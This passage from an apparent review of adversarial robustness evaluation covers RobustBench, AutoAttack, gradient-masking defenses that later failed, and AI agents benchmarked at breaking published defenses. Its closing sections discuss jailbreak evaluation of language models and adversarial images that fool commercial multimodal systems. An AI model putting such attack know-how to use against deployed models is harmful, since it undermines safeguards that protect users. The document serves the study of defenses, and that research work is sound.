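- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, such as those using thermometer encoding. Breaking them takes either black-box attacks, which tend to be weaker, or a substitute gradient that someone has to design for each defense.
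- **Models that make random choices.** Averaging gradients does not always overcome the randomness. The model may also give different answers to the same image, so robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning.
- **Models that run an optimization loop on each input**, such as Defense-GAN. Attackers usually have to design a loss by hand for each of these.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They said in 2021 that they would lift the restrictions once someone found a reliable standard test for such models. The project's page, which includes models from as late as 2024, still lists all three restrictions.

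### Can a fixed test replace a hand-built attack?

Tramèr and colleagues, who had broken 13 defenses by hand, argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For any given attack, they reasoned, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust, so a fixed set of attacks always leaves room for a bad defense to pass. AutoAttack's evaluation had covered four of their 13 defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples, because it looks only for wrong answers.

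Croce and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks are valuable, but say these attacks take too long and vary too much between defenses to support a fair ranking. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and too few did. For models that meet the three rules, Croce and colleagues say a
standard test with AutoAttack is accurate in most cases. They added a warning for results that look unreliable, and they list any lower accuracy that an outside attack achieves.

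So the two sides disagree less than it first appears. The argument of Tramèr and colleagues does apply to models that meet the rules, since a defense can follow them and still exploit some other weakness of the four attacks. Researchers can even tune their defenses to a public, unchanging test without meaning to. But the argument is only that such defenses can exist, and we need evidence to know how often they appear among real submissions.

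In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose the set of attacks. Starting with none, it repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They proved that this rule reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and total number of steps on the model used to build the set. They built one set for each of two threat models, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model each time, and ran the sets unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defenses. In 29 cases, the accuracy was lower than any previously recorded. Automation can therefore improve on AutoAttack among models that meet the rules. However, the program chose from known attacks, including AutoAttack's own, so it could not identify why those attacks failed to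 break a new kind of defense.

AI agents can attempt the part of the job that Tramèr and colleagues said needed a person, which is reading a paper and designing an attack for its defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the paper and code for a defense and asked them to write an attack. They found 211 suitably varied papers with public code but could get the code from only 46 running, which suggests how much work RobustBench saves by collecting trained models. In the final version of the paper, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the defenses in their original research code and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. The success rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the research defenses, and the newer Opus 4 broke 30%. These results are from 2025, so the share is probably higher now. Carlini and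 colleagues caution that a successful attack does not prove a defense worthless, because they may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

### What the exclusions cost

RobustBench's rules make its figures more reliable by leaving out the defenses that are hardest to test. They would have excluded at least five of the seven ICLR 2018 defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. A low rate of overestimation on the leaderboard would therefore be weak evidence that claims are accurate for defenses that use randomness, or that clean up each image with a long computation before classifying it. Earlier claims about these kinds of defense were among those that failed most often.

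Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could also discourage work on the excluded methods, some of which have merit. One of the main ways to prove that a classifier is robust, for example, relies on randomness. A team with a good randomized defense can publish a proof or build its own adaptive attack, but the defense can't appear in the ranking that other researchers use to judge progress.

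## What the leaderboard and later tests show about self-correction

For each defense it admits, RobustBench's public leaderboard gives the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any recorded attack has reached. Comparing the two shows whether another attack has lowered the AutoAttack figure. On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, ranked by best known robust accuracy.

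The two figures differ for 16 of the 98 models. In 11 cases the gap is at most 0.13 points, and the lower figure comes from the defense's own paper, which reports the result of adding one more attack to AutoAttack. A twelfth model has a gap of 0.37 points. The other four have gaps of more than one point: the k-Winners-Take-All model (11.10 points), a Stable Neural ODE model (7.08) and two MeanSparse models (3.14 and 2.18).

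### k-Winners-Take-All and the warning flag

k-Winners-Take-All is the defense by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the k largest values in each layer, which makes the output jump as the image changes. The gradient describes only the stretch up to the next jump, so it is a poor guide to what lies beyond. AutoAttack had cut the reported 52.4% to 18.50%.

Croce and colleagues noticed that more than 10 points of this drop came from Square Attack, after the white-box attacks had finished. Square Attack searches at random, so a second run can succeed on an image where the first one failed. They ran it 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. According to a note on the leaderboard, Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 0.16% with an attack built for this defense. They attacked a different network that used the same defense, so their result can't replace the 7.40%, but it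 suggests that figure is still too high.

Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000) beyond the white-box attacks. The leaderboard marks such results as potentially unreliable, and in 2021 k-Winners-Take-All was the only model with the mark. AutoAttack also warns when a model breaks one of RobustBench's admission rules, for example by making random choices.

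The 0.2-point test catches defenses that weaken the white-box attacks so much that Square Attack, a random search, does better. If a defense weakens those attacks only a little, they can still outperform Square Attack, and no warning appears. The leaderboard appears to flag the Stable Neural ODE model but neither of the MeanSparse models. It lists the status of 31 other models, none later than 2021, as unknown.

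### Three gains that disappeared

The Stable Neural ODE and MeanSparse models each add a component to an adversarially trained network. The original networks are also on the leaderboard, so readers can easily check whether the component helped.

A neural ODE passes a network's internal values through a differential equation. The Stable Neural ODE, from NeurIPS 2021, uses an equation with stable resting points, so that the values from two slightly different images should converge to the same point. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, almost five points above any other model on the list from that year. Adding a transfer attack lowered this to 64.20%. That attack ran Auto-PGD on the original network, without the ODE component, and tried the resulting images on the full model.

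MeanSparse replaces any internal value that is close to its average with that average. If the average is 2 and the cutoff is 0.5, every value between 1.5 and 2.5 becomes 2. This removes small disturbances, but it also makes the gradient zero in that range. The lower figures come from Auto-PGD with BPDA, the technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for steps with no useful gradient.

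The table compares each model with its original network. The CIFAR-100 row comes from the RobustBench list of 3 April 2026.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known | Apparent gain in points | Gain after the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | +4.72 | −2.36 |
| MeanSparse, 94-layer network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
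| MeanSparse, 70-layer network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | +2.12 | −0.41 |

Every gain became a small loss. The same holds on ImageNet, where the model list kept by Croce and colleagues gives 58.92% for one MeanSparse network and 59.56% for the plain network of the same design. The results no longer provide evidence that the components help, but they don't prove that the components do harm, because the modified networks faced an extra attack and a similar effort might lower the figures for the original networks too.

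If RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone, instead of by the lowest robust accuracy found so far, a MeanSparse model would be first on the CIFAR-10 list, and researchers would have had reason to build on it.

### When the two figures agree

For the other 82 models, the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure are the same. Either stronger attacks failed, or nobody ran one and reported the result, and the leaderboard doesn't show which. It is probably missing some existing results. For example, none of the notes on the CIFAR-10 list credits the attacks by Liu, Peng and Tang, which beat 29 of the recorded figures in 2022.

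Agreement between attacks means more when many people have tried to break the model. Mądry and colleagues ran a public contest to attack their CIFAR-10 model, and Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best two attacks were 0.03 points apart. Few other models have had that much attention. Researchers with a new attack usually tried it on the same two well-known defenses, partly because those were easy to obtain.

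All five models with a gap above 0.13 points changed how the network computes its answer. Four are described above, and the fifth mixes the outputs of two classifiers. No recorded attack has beaten AutoAttack by more than 0.13 points on a model that changed only the training method, the data or the size of a standard network. Five cases are a small sample, and they depend on which models people chose to attack. Still, an AutoAttack figure probably deserves more trust when the defense is a new way of training than when it is a new component.

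### What improved

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list rose by almost 30 points between 2018 and 2024. The table shows each year's new record, based on the best known robust accuracy and the publication dates on the leaderboard. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the width.

| Year | Model | Robust accuracy | Network | Extra training images |
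|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real images |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real images |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real images |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

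The leading models still use forms of adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the 2024 model learned from about 6,000 times as many synthetic images as real ones. Clean accuracy also improved, from 87.14% to 93.68%, close to the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the list.

Better training methods account for part of the rise. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra images, the best robust accuracy rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 58.04% in 2022, and no later entry of that kind has beaten it. So about half of the 30-point rise came without a larger network or more data. The best model on the leaderboard still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images at this budget.

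Outside researchers can also check claims more easily than they could in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues spent much of their time rebuilding the defenses they wanted to test. In 2021, RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues maintain, offered 39 downloadable models for this CIFAR-10 setting, and the list has since grown to 76. Researchers can load and attack one with a few lines of code.

It is harder to show how far testing habits have changed. *Less Is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, calls AutoAttack "widely recognized" as a standard, but no one seems to have published a count of how many recent defense papers use it or how many add an adaptive attack. The closest is a rough estimate by Tramèr and colleagues that nearly all papers tried adaptive attacks by 2020. The leaderboard can't provide these counts, and its public table omits the robustness figure from each defense's own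 paper. A team that runs AutoAttack before publishing will also report that result, which removes the kind of overestimate that Croce and Hein measured but not any error that AutoAttack itself misses.

The leaderboard also provides almost no evidence about defenses from 2025 and 2026, because the April 2026 list has no entry dated after 2024. The RobustBench code last changed in about March 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to AutoAttack's code to May 2024.

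### Failures that continued outside the rules

Defenses that RobustBench excludes continued to fail in familiar ways. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Croce and others tested nine of these in a 2022 study of defenses that adapt to each input at test time, a type that RobustBench's third rule excludes.

AutoAttack can overstate robustness when researchers use it on a model it doesn't suit, as happened with a defense called "ensemble everything everywhere." Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would have been close to the record. Their defense makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and gives them all to one network. It then takes a prediction from each of several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which stops any single layer from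 deciding the answer.

They had two reasons for confidence besides the AutoAttack result. When they changed a blank image without limit to make the model classify it as a cat, for example, the result had catlike features. This matched the behavior of earlier robust models and suggested that the gradients were working.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. They first ran Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which a competent attack should always pass. The original attack passed only 60% of the time, partly because of the random noise and partly because of CrossMax. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier model, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. Each row below the PGD row adds something to the attack in the row above.

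| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged gradients (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These results come from only 100 test images, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations of about 1.5 to 4 points. They are too imprecise to rank similar models but more than precise enough to show a drop of 50 points. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the released code. They could not test the larger models behind the 72% figure because those were not public.

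Ordinary PGD with many steps beat AutoAttack here, and none of the techniques in the table was new. The attackers also made a mistake, as with stochastic activation pruning in 2018. Their first version ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the error, and the corrected attack still broke the defense. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

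Purification defenses, which try to clean an image before classifying it, have failed later tests more than once. Several use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lee and Kim broke one such defense and proposed an improved version, but tested the new version only against the attack that had broken the original. A NeurIPS 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues, summarized in Talluri's review of robustness testing, *AUTO-ART* (2026), found that diffusion-based defenses collapse under attack. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and sampled too few of its random choices. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies of an image did not prevent the failure.

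Räber and colleagues studied purifiers that compress an image and then rebuild it. They were retesting an idea from Räber's earlier work, which they found had been inadequately evaluated. On ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, JPEG compression left a standard classifier with 0.24% accuracy under their strongest attack. Purifiers that fill in realistic detail did better, with one method keeping 21.18% accuracy in its most realistic setting and 8.60% in its least realistic. They argue that realism itself makes the attack harder and that gradient masking does not explain the difference.

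That may be right, but the figures are weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks used 10 steps of PGD unless otherwise stated. At 4/255, the best purifier had 39.00% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 34.96%, but that figure comes from AutoAttack, a much harder test, so the two numbers don't show which defense is more robust.

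### Whether checking can keep up

Correction depends on researchers retesting published defenses, and they get little credit for it. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defense a research contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to cover eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses at once, and a flawed defense may go untested for years or never be tested.

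AI agents could make individual tests easy enough to run routinely. The best agent in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, broke 21% of the research defenses, and the best in the final version broke 37%. Giving the early agents a published attack on the same defense made little difference, so a lack of ideas was not the main obstacle.

Meanwhile, much of the field has moved from image classifiers to large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They point out that robustness to small changes in an image is still largely unsolved after a decade, even though almost everything about that problem favored the evaluator. Many of those advantages disappear when the task is to stop a language model from producing harmful text:

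- A wrong class label is easy to recognize. Harmful text has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it, and that model can be wrong or open to attack itself.
- A budget of 8/255 limits the attacker. A prompt can be anything, and some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model.
- Gradients are less useful for text than for images. Attacks written by people still beat automated ones, so an equivalent of AutoAttack would miss the worst cases.
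- RobustBench tests fixed copies of each model. Companies change their closed models without notice, which makes it hard to repeat a result.

Rando and colleagues also consider several objections. One is that we should expect slower progress now that the field has finally moved from a toy problem to real security. Another is that newer language models have been shown to be harder to attack. The researchers accept that this may generally be true, but say it mostly reflects better resistance to typical attacks, while most models still fail against the strongest ones. The history of image defenses supports their caution, since many of those defenses also resisted the usual attacks until someone designed a better one.

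The older problem of adversarial images also persists. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image models to create pictures that also fooled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.
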